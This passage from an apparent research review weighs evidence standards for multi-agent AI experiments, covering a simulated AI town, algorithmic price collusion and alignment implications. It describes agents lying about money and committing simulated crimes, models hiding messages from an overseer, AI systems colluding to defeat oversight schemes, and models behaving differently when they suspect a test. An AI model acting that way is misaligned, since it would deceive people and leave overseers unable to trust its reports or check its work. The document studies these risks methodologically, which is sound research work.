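News reports turned these results into a ranking. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest and said that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days. Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They ran each town several times, but don't say how many times, and report one representative run of each. They write that the overall behaviour was consistent across runs but the numbers varied. They also chose inexpensive models rather than each company's best.

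The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini agents broke the rules slightly more often per action than Grok agents, but all the Gemini agents survived. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies about money, usually from agents that asked others for credits while holding some. However, it lasted much longer than the Grok town, and the two had about the same number of confirmed lies per day (1.2 for Claude and 1.0 for Grok).

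Extinction is a particularly poor measure of violence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the published logs that the agents appear to have died because they ran out of energy, not because others attacked them. The GPT-5-mini agents also died, after committing only two crimes. In the researchers' own version of the town, agents often died while they still had credits they could have used to recharge.

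The prompts also gave agents reasons to misbehave. Each agent had to maintain a level of influence. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, but also described physical violence as criminal. One agent, Anchor, was a conflict mediator, but its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict" and use methods including "physical confrontations". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal actions to create moral dilemmas. The resulting crimes show how models respond to conflicting instructions, which is a narrower finding than violence emerging from social life.

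### Repeating the town experiment

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the released prompts and logs, because the original software is not public. Three runs with the same rules and no enforcement produced between 0 and 33 crimes, which is the best indication of how much such results vary. One run per model would therefore be a weak basis for comparing models whose crime counts differ by less than 33, although variation of this size could hardly explain a gap between 0 and 683.

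In two later sets of runs, Anchor committed 90 and 86 percent of all crimes, and the other nine agents rarely committed any. Anchor was an unusually aggressive role, but the role alone was not enough to make an agent commit most of the crimes. In the original mixed town, where Gemini controlled Anchor, Anchor committed only 3 of the 237 crimes, while two other Gemini agents committed 216.

The new town is not an independent replication of the Grok result. Its designers adjusted the rules until the agents behaved much like those in the original Grok town, and they used a newer Grok model because the old one was no longer available. Their runs lasted only two or three simulated days. They also counted intimidation as a crime, and it made up most of the crimes they recorded, while the original count covered punches, thefts and arson.

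Akkil and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from the mixed town that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, an effect they call normative drift. Their main example is Kade, a Claude agent that committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If each action had been equally likely to be a violation in both towns, all three would have fallen in the mixed town about a third of the time by chance. A better reason to suspect the neighbours' influence is that, according to the log, Kade threatened and robbed an agent that had burned down its home.

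Grok's violation rate changed far more, from 4.6 percent of actions among other Grok agents to 0.4 percent in the mixed town. But Grok controlled all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one, and Anchor was not one of them. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. Anchor's absence probably does not explain the whole drop, since Grok agents in less combative roles also broke rules often. Grok's violation rate as Kade, for example, was 3.6 percent.

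The towns also provide an example of messages that had little effect. Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When Akkil and colleagues checked the voting and payment records of all five towns, they could confirm only two vote trades, one of which the recipient later refunded, and no completed bribes. Someone who read only the messages would have thought corruption was widespread.

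### Which design choices recur

The choice of partners affects pricing and conventions differently. Pricing programs that trained with one partner no longer kept prices high when they were paired with a new one, because a learned punishment works only if the other program responds to it as expected. Agents in the naming game reached consensus even though they had a different partner almost every time, because a convention works with any agent that shares it.

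Randomness is a factor here too, but its source differs. In the Q-learning experiments, the experimenter sets how much the programs explore. Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute weak conventions to the agents' greater tendency to try the alternative, which depends on the model and its history. De Marzo and colleagues varied the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output and found no substantial difference in how agents followed the majority. Experimenters may therefore have no simple way to adjust exploration in language models to test its effect.

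Labels affect the choices of language models but not those of Q-learning programs, whose tables would work just as well if the prices had no names. Language models choose A more often than other letters and "yes" more often than "no", and a similar bias toward round numbers may help explain why three pricing agents settled on exactly $2.00. Researchers can check for this by changing the labels while keeping the payoffs the same.

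The price grid and learning time matter mainly in pricing experiments. Adding more letters to the naming game did not prevent consensus, and agents choosing between meaningless letters lose nothing comparable to the profit a firm loses while its program learns.

The number of runs matters in every experiment, but it matters most when there is no theoretical benchmark. Calvano and colleagues could compare 1,000 sessions at each setting with a known competitive price. Nobody can calculate how many crimes a town of ten agents should have, so researchers can only compare one town with another, and a single run of each cannot show how much two towns with identical setups would differ.

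## Standards of evidence for claims about AI alignment

The same experiment can be good evidence for one claim about AI alignment and poor evidence for another. Researchers cite multi-agent results in support of four kinds of claim:

- A possibility claim is that agents can show the behaviour, without instruction, under at least one set of conditions.
- A causal claim is that a particular mechanism, such as the threat of retaliation, produces the behaviour.
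- A tendency claim is that agents often show the behaviour under ordinary conditions.
- A deployment claim is that systems already in use show it.

Let $P(B\mid d)$ be the chance that a run with design $d$ produces behaviour $B$. A possibility claim needs only one design for which this chance is above zero. A tendency claim concerns the average

$$T=\sum_d w(d)\,P(B\mid d),$$

where the weight $w(d)$ is the share of real situations that resemble design $d$. A causal claim compares the chance of the behaviour when the mechanism can operate with the chance when it cannot, while the rest of the design stays the same.

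More runs of one design give a better estimate of $P(B\mid d)$ but no information about the weights. Suppose a behaviour appears in 95 percent of runs under one design and 5 percent under each of nine others, and all ten are equally common in practice. The tendency is then 14 percent, and adding runs to the first design does not change it. Calvano and colleagues measured the behaviour of their programs very precisely, with 1,000 sessions at each of 10,000 settings, but nearly all those sessions used one market, one algorithm and an identical rival.

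The four claims are not successive levels of proof. For example, prices may rise in a real market for reasons nobody has identified, and a behaviour whose cause is well understood may almost never occur outside the laboratory.

### What one alignment report needs

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make all four kinds of claim. They divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This definition is broader than Harrington's because it does not require punishment.

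Hammond and colleagues' main claim about markets is that AI systems can collude even when their developers do not intend it, since the systems might learn that collusion is profitable. This is a claim about what is possible, and the 2020 simulations are the right kind of evidence for it. Hammond and colleagues describe that evidence fairly, saying that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or limited to "simple settings".

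Hammond and colleagues' case study of German petrol stations concludes that the results "strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their pricing strategies to collude". This is a claim about how deployed software behaved and about what caused the stations' higher margins. But the researchers could not see the software, so the higher margins do not show that it had adapted. Hammond and colleagues also list Bol.com as a documented instance of algorithmic collusion, although the pricing software there consisted mostly of if-then rules.

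The prediction that the risk of collusion will probably increase as firms deploy more advanced systems is a claim about a tendency. The evidence for it is mixed, because some better learners punish price cuts sooner and others move to competitive prices.

The argument most important to alignment concerns safety methods that depend on AI systems not cooperating. In adversarial training, for example, one system may look for inputs that make another fail. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people check work they could not easily check alone. If the checking system and the system it checks could collude unnoticed, the check might be worthless.

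This argument only has to show that collusion is possible, because one reliable way around a safeguard is enough to defeat it. But the collusion must be possible under oversight, which pricing games don't test. Sellers in these games share an interest in high prices from the start, whereas a model rewarded for finding another model's errors has no such common interest with it unless something in its training creates one. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for tests of whether AI systems can collude in safety-critical situations.

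Their closest evidence comes from Motwani and colleagues, who had one language model hide a message in ordinary-looking text for another model to read. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. The experimenters told the models to hide the messages, so the result shows an ability that collusion might require but doesn't show that models would use it unprompted.

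### Requirements for a practical threat

In the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues proposed five minimum requirements for a claim that a pricing algorithm colludes in a way that matters in practice:

1. Demand varies at random.
2. The firms do not know how demand depends on prices, and their algorithms use no information that only someone who knew this could have.
3. Researchers measure the gain from collusion by what the firm actually wants, such as its total discounted profit, including profit earned during learning.
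4. The firms do not start their algorithms under synchronised conditions.
5. The algorithm also performs well against a range of reasonable competitive algorithms.

The 2020 baseline does not meet the second requirement. Its programs have no model of demand, but the experimenters needed the demand formula to build the price grid around the competitive and monopoly prices and to fill each program's starting table with average profits.

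For the fifth requirement, den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard algorithm that gradually chooses prices with better past results more often. The table gives a firm's score on the profit-gain scale, using discounted profit at a discount factor of 0.9999:

| Firm's algorithm | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

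The choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, although both would earn more if both used Q-learning. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, the two algorithms yield almost the same profit.

This is weaker evidence against learned collusion than it seems. The scores cover 84,516 periods, and with the exploration setting used, a Q-learning program still chooses at random 71 percent of the time at the end of that run. Its score of 0.49 against another Q-learning program is about what two firms would earn by choosing prices at random. The contest therefore shows that learning slowly reduces earnings, but it doesn't show how Exp3 would do against programs that had already learned to punish price cuts.

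The abstract of the 2026 journal version repeats the objections about timescale, synchronisation and rival algorithms but does not mention random or unknown demand. In it, den Boer and colleagues say that whether autonomous collusion is a potential threat "remains to be seen". They advise competition agencies to be suspicious mainly of software that carries out a cartel agreement or was coded to collude.

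These requirements concern competing firms, and the one about synchronisation matters less for alignment. Unlike rival firms, a single AI company can easily run thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions, and may use some to monitor others. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate and that AI agents may often meet agents based on the same chatbot. It is therefore realistic to assume matched agents in some oversight systems, though not in many markets.

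Den Boer and colleagues would also allow an exception to the fifth requirement if there is an explanation of why a firm would use an algorithm that performs poorly against competitive rivals. Harrington's managers might be such a case, since they keep software because profits went up, even though they do not understand it.

### Evidence of punishment

Pai and colleagues are less concerned with realism than with proof that deviations are unprofitable, but their table of nine peer-reviewed studies uses a weaker test. It records punishment if prices returned to the high level after a forced price cut. A rival that ignored the cut would also charge the high price in the next period, so the test cannot distinguish punishment from no response. Even so, the table gives a clear yes to only three studies, all of which used table-based Q-learning.

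Pai and colleagues also judge that instability or poor optimisation usually explains high prices among agents with neural networks. They cite a comparison by Deng and colleagues in which no algorithm credibly punished deviations. One of the algorithms was soft actor-critic, which Frick later used, finding punishment in a minority of cases. Since two studies can use an algorithm with the same name and produce different results on whether it learns to retaliate, readers need to know exactly how each researcher set it up and how many runs succeeded.

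### Reporting standards from reinforcement learning

Frick cites a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues as finding that in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, agents routinely fail to learn any sensible behaviour in about two thirds of trials on continuous control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot. Good reports therefore include the number of random seeds, the full distribution of results, how each algorithm was tuned, and the code. A random seed fixes all the random choices in a run, so runs with different seeds show how much the result depends on chance.

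The number of seeds limits what a researcher can say even when every run agrees. If all $n$ independent runs show a behaviour, the data are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 26 percent for 10 runs, 3 percent for 100 and 0.3 percent for 1,000. Ten runs are enough to support a claim that the behaviour is possible, but they leave much doubt about how reliably it appears.

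The same average can also describe very different sets of runs. A mean profit gain of 30 percent could come from every run gaining 30 percent, or from three runs in ten reaching the monopoly level while the rest stayed competitive. Frick published the distribution, which shows most runs earned roughly what random pricing would (a gain of 40 percent by Frick's calculation), while about one in ten exceeded 50 percent.

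Equal tuning matters whenever researchers compare algorithms. When den Boer and colleagues compared Q-learning with Exp3, they set Exp3's single parameter to its theoretical optimum at each discount factor but kept Q-learning's learning rate and exploration schedule at the 2020 values throughout. Faster-fading exploration might have narrowed the gap, so the results partly compare a tuned algorithm with an untuned one.

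When code is available, others can check it for mistakes. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes a translation of the original 2020 program from Fortran into Python, which again produced profit gains of 70 to 90 percent. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the original result. The translation does not test whether the result is an artifact of the experiment's design, because it keeps the same design choices.

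### How uncertain Frick's 36 percent is

Frick's 36 percent is the share of unprofitable cuts among 200 forced price cuts, two from each of 100 simulations. The published confidence interval of 30 to 43 percent comes from resampling the cuts as if they were 200 independent results. But the two programs in a simulation trained together, so their results may be related. If $r$ is the correlation between the two results in the same simulation, the standard error is

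$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times0.64\,(1+r)}{200}}.$$

The same correlation determines how often neither program could gain by undercutting, which is the condition for the high price to be a mutual best response to single cuts. That share is

$$0.36^2+0.36\times0.64\,r.$$

| Correlation within a simulation | 95% interval for the share of unprofitable cuts | Simulations in which neither cut pays |
|---|---|---|
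| 0 | 30–43% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28–44% | 24% |
| 1 | 27–46% | 36% |

Frick writes in the abstract that punishments made deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations, so that high prices were mutual best responses. If this is true, the two price cuts in each simulation always gave the same result, so there were effectively 100 independent observations and the interval should be 27 to 46 percent. If the published interval is right because the cuts were independent, both cuts were unprofitable in only about 13 percent of simulations. Frick could settle this by reporting how many simulations had zero, one or two unprofitable cuts.

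Each interval covers only chance differences between runs of one design. Frick reports that changing the algorithm's settings mainly changes the share of simulations that pass the deviation test. The 36 percent therefore estimates $P(B\mid d)$ for one choice of settings, and is weak evidence of how often such algorithms would collude in general. The fall to 30 percent with three firms is small enough to be due to chance.

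### An ordered procedure

The requirements and reporting standards can be combined into one procedure. The first seven steps apply to any multi-agent experiment, and the last four only to those that use language models.

| Step | Claims it serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the behaviour by the agents' strategies as well as by the outcome | Possibility, cause | Fewer results qualify |
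| 2. Run a negative control | Cause | Another full set of runs |
| 3. Vary each design choice separately | Cause, tendency | Many more designs to run |
| 4. Force deviations in both directions | Possibility, cause | Little computing, but access to the trained agents |
| 5. Use cross-play and unfamiliar settings | Tendency, deployment | Low for frozen agents, high if they keep learning |
| 6. State the real length of a period | Deployment | Almost nothing |
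| 7. Report every run and release the code | All four | Time to prepare, and less tidy results |
| 8. Reword the prompt | Cause, tendency | Every extra wording repeats the experiment |
| 9. Use several model families | Tendency | The same, plus access to each model |
| 10. Check for knowledge from training data | Cause | New games or disguised versions of old ones |
| 11. Check whether the model suspects a test | Tendency, deployment | Realistic materials, and answers that are hard to interpret |

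Researchers should define collusion before they see the prices, because afterwards they can choose whichever definition fits. The definition should also match the claim. High prices are enough for a claim about harm to buyers, but a claim that agents enforce an unspoken agreement needs evidence about how the agents respond to each other.

The next step is the negative control, which tests whether agents that cannot punish reach the same high prices. If they do, there is little point in mapping the conditions under which punishment supposedly sustains those prices. The control agents need to be tuned separately, because removing memory or patience also changes how quickly an agent learns.

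Varying the design takes more resources than any other step. An experiment with six design choices and three options for each needs 13 designs if the researcher changes one choice at a time, but 729 to cover every combination. Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when several choices change together. It can also fail to isolate the effect of a single choice. For example, Klein's finer price grid also gave the programs less experience with each price.

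Deviation tests are comparatively easy to run because the agents are already trained. They should cover price rises and lasting price changes as well as one-off price cuts, because agents may punish any departure from their usual prices and still lose to a rival that deviates over a longer period.

Cross-play also takes little compute while the agents are frozen. One hundred trained pairs contain 200 agents, which can form 19,800 new pairs, and a random sample of these is enough. The researcher should then let some of the new pairs keep learning, because a one-day interruption has different consequences from a ten-year one. Random demand, staggered starting times and competitive algorithms should also be added at this stage, as den Boer and colleagues require.

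### Extra checks for language models

Testing language models under varied conditions quickly takes a lot of computing. Five wordings, four models and 20 runs of each combination make 400 runs. With two agents and 300 periods in each run, that requires 240,000 decisions. Tsoukalas and colleagues used more than 2,000 hours of computing even though they kept the basic prompt fixed. They chose an open model partly so that others could repeat the work, which may be impossible with a hosted model once its owner withdraws it.

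Results from a single prompt wording or model can show that a behaviour is possible, but not that AI systems tend towards it, because both choices can affect the results. Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewording a prompt, and Lee found large differences between model families.

Knowledge from training data matters mainly for claims about what caused the agents' behaviour. Changing the numbers in a market can't rule out a remembered strategy, and neither can asking a model whether it recognises the game. A more informative test is an unfamiliar game in which the textbook strategy would lose money. If the agents use that strategy anyway, they are probably repeating something they learned in training.

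A model may also suspect that it is being tested. A market with two nameless firms, one product and perfectly regular sales data does not look much like a real one, and Retail Systems reported that models in the vending-machine simulation knew they were in a simulation. This suspicion could make a model less likely to collude, because it expects an evaluator to disapprove, or more likely to, because a simulated market has no real customers.

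If a model colludes while suspecting a test, the result is still evidence that it can collude, but a poor guide to how often it would do so in real use. If the model does not collude, the researcher learns much less, because the model might behave differently when it believes nobody is watching.

A model may mention in its written reasoning that it could be in a test, but it can also suspect a test without writing so, or mention one without changing its decision. Asking the model during the run could plant the suspicion, so a researcher can instead show the record of the run to a separate copy of the model and ask how likely it is that the business is real.

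Changing the cues and comparing behaviour is better still. With the payoffs held constant, one version of the prompt could state that the market is simulated, while another could include ordinary invoices, customer complaints and gaps in the sales data. A difference in prices would show that the cues matter, but it would not prove that suspicion was the reason, because language models also respond to the story around a game. Using several stories, each with and without signs of a test, would help to separate the two effects.

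### Three studies under the procedure

| Step | Calvano and colleagues, 2020 | Frick, 2026 | Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | High prices supported by punishment | High prices and an unprofitable price cut | Stable, high prices only |
| Negative control | Myopic and memoryless programs | None in the main experiments | Myopic agents |
| Design choices | Learning rate and exploration in every combination; market features one at a time | Algorithm settings and number of firms | Patience, data, model size, algorithm and number of firms |
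| Deviations | One-period cuts of different sizes | One-period and five-period cuts, and a range of other prices | None |
| Cross-play | Rematched programs, with further learning | Left for future work | Mixed pairs, including Q-learning rivals |
| Real time | Period length left open | One hour, so about six years of learning | Up to 1,000 periods, or six weeks at one price an hour |
| Runs and code | 1,000 sessions per setting, mostly as averages; replicated in another programming language | 100 runs, with the distribution and the code | Ten runs per main condition, mostly as averages |
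| Language-model checks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Two model families, one basic prompt |
| Best-supported claim | Possibility, with partial evidence of the cause | Possibility with faster learning | Possibility of high prices, and an effect of stated patience |

The study by Calvano and colleagues completed more of the steps than the two later studies, which is unusual for early work on a question. Its weakest part is the causal evidence. Lambin disputes the memoryless control on the basis of a replication, and other economists have found that a longer plan can exploit the trained programs.

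Frick addressed the objection about learning time but did not repeat the controls. The forced deviations show that some rivals retaliated, but they do not show how high prices would have been if the same algorithm could not react to past prices. Testing a version of the actor that ignores past prices would provide that comparison with modest extra effort.

Tsoukalas and colleagues test the most varied set of rivals but provide the least evidence about strategies. Their results with myopic pairs support a causal claim about the prompt, which is narrower than the claim that patient agents keep prices high because they fear retaliation. Forcing agents to deviate would test the broader claim without retraining them.

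None of the three studies can support a claim about deployment, even with a perfect score on the first five steps, because all their markets are simulated.

### The case for precaution

A supporter of early action could object that these standards are too demanding. If one sound experiment shows that agents can collude without instruction, regulators already know that the danger is real. Evidence from realistic conditions may come only after companies have deployed the systems, when the harm has begun and outsiders cannot inspect the software. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that today's multi-agent systems are rare and often tightly controlled, but that current progress makes it urgent to evaluate the risks and prepare to reduce them.

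Some of those systems are coming into use. Tsoukalas and colleagues cite Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, and a US Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

Hartline gives a reason not to wait for causal evidence. A regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller that sets prices naively, without optimising, from one that manipulates the market. Hartline concludes that keeping prices competitive requires regulating both, though this may be difficult in practice.

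How much evidence a precaution needs depends on what it costs. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would prevent a fraction $e$ of a loss $L$. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds

$$\frac{C}{eL}.$$

In a hypothetical case with a possible loss of 1,000, a rule requiring firms to keep records of their pricing software might cost 1 and prevent half the loss, so it would be worthwhile if the probability of the loss were above 0.2 percent. A ban that cost 200 and prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile only above 20 percent. An existence proof shows that the probability is not zero. That may be enough to justify keeping records, testing systems before release and doing more research, but an expensive restriction needs evidence that the behaviour tends to occur.

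The fraction $e$ depends on the cause, so a precaution based on a misunderstood experiment may do nothing or make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Cartea and colleagues in which a larger minimum price step hindered collusion. In Klein's market, larger steps made collusive equilibria more common. A regulator who read only one of these studies and imposed a minimum step to lower prices could raise them instead.

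The objection is strongest when an experiment finds no collusion. Every realistic feature added to an experiment, such as noisy demand, unfamiliar rivals or a short training time, makes collusion harder to learn. A failure to find it may therefore reflect the limits of current algorithms, which better ones could overcome after deployment. Researchers who want to show that a system is safe should make collusion as easy as possible, with identical agents, long training, shared rewards and a private channel. This is the opposite of what den Boer and colleagues recommend for showing that a system is dangerous. If two models still report each other's errors under those conditions, that is better evidence for an oversight scheme than the same result from a realistic test in which they had little opportunity to learn to collude.
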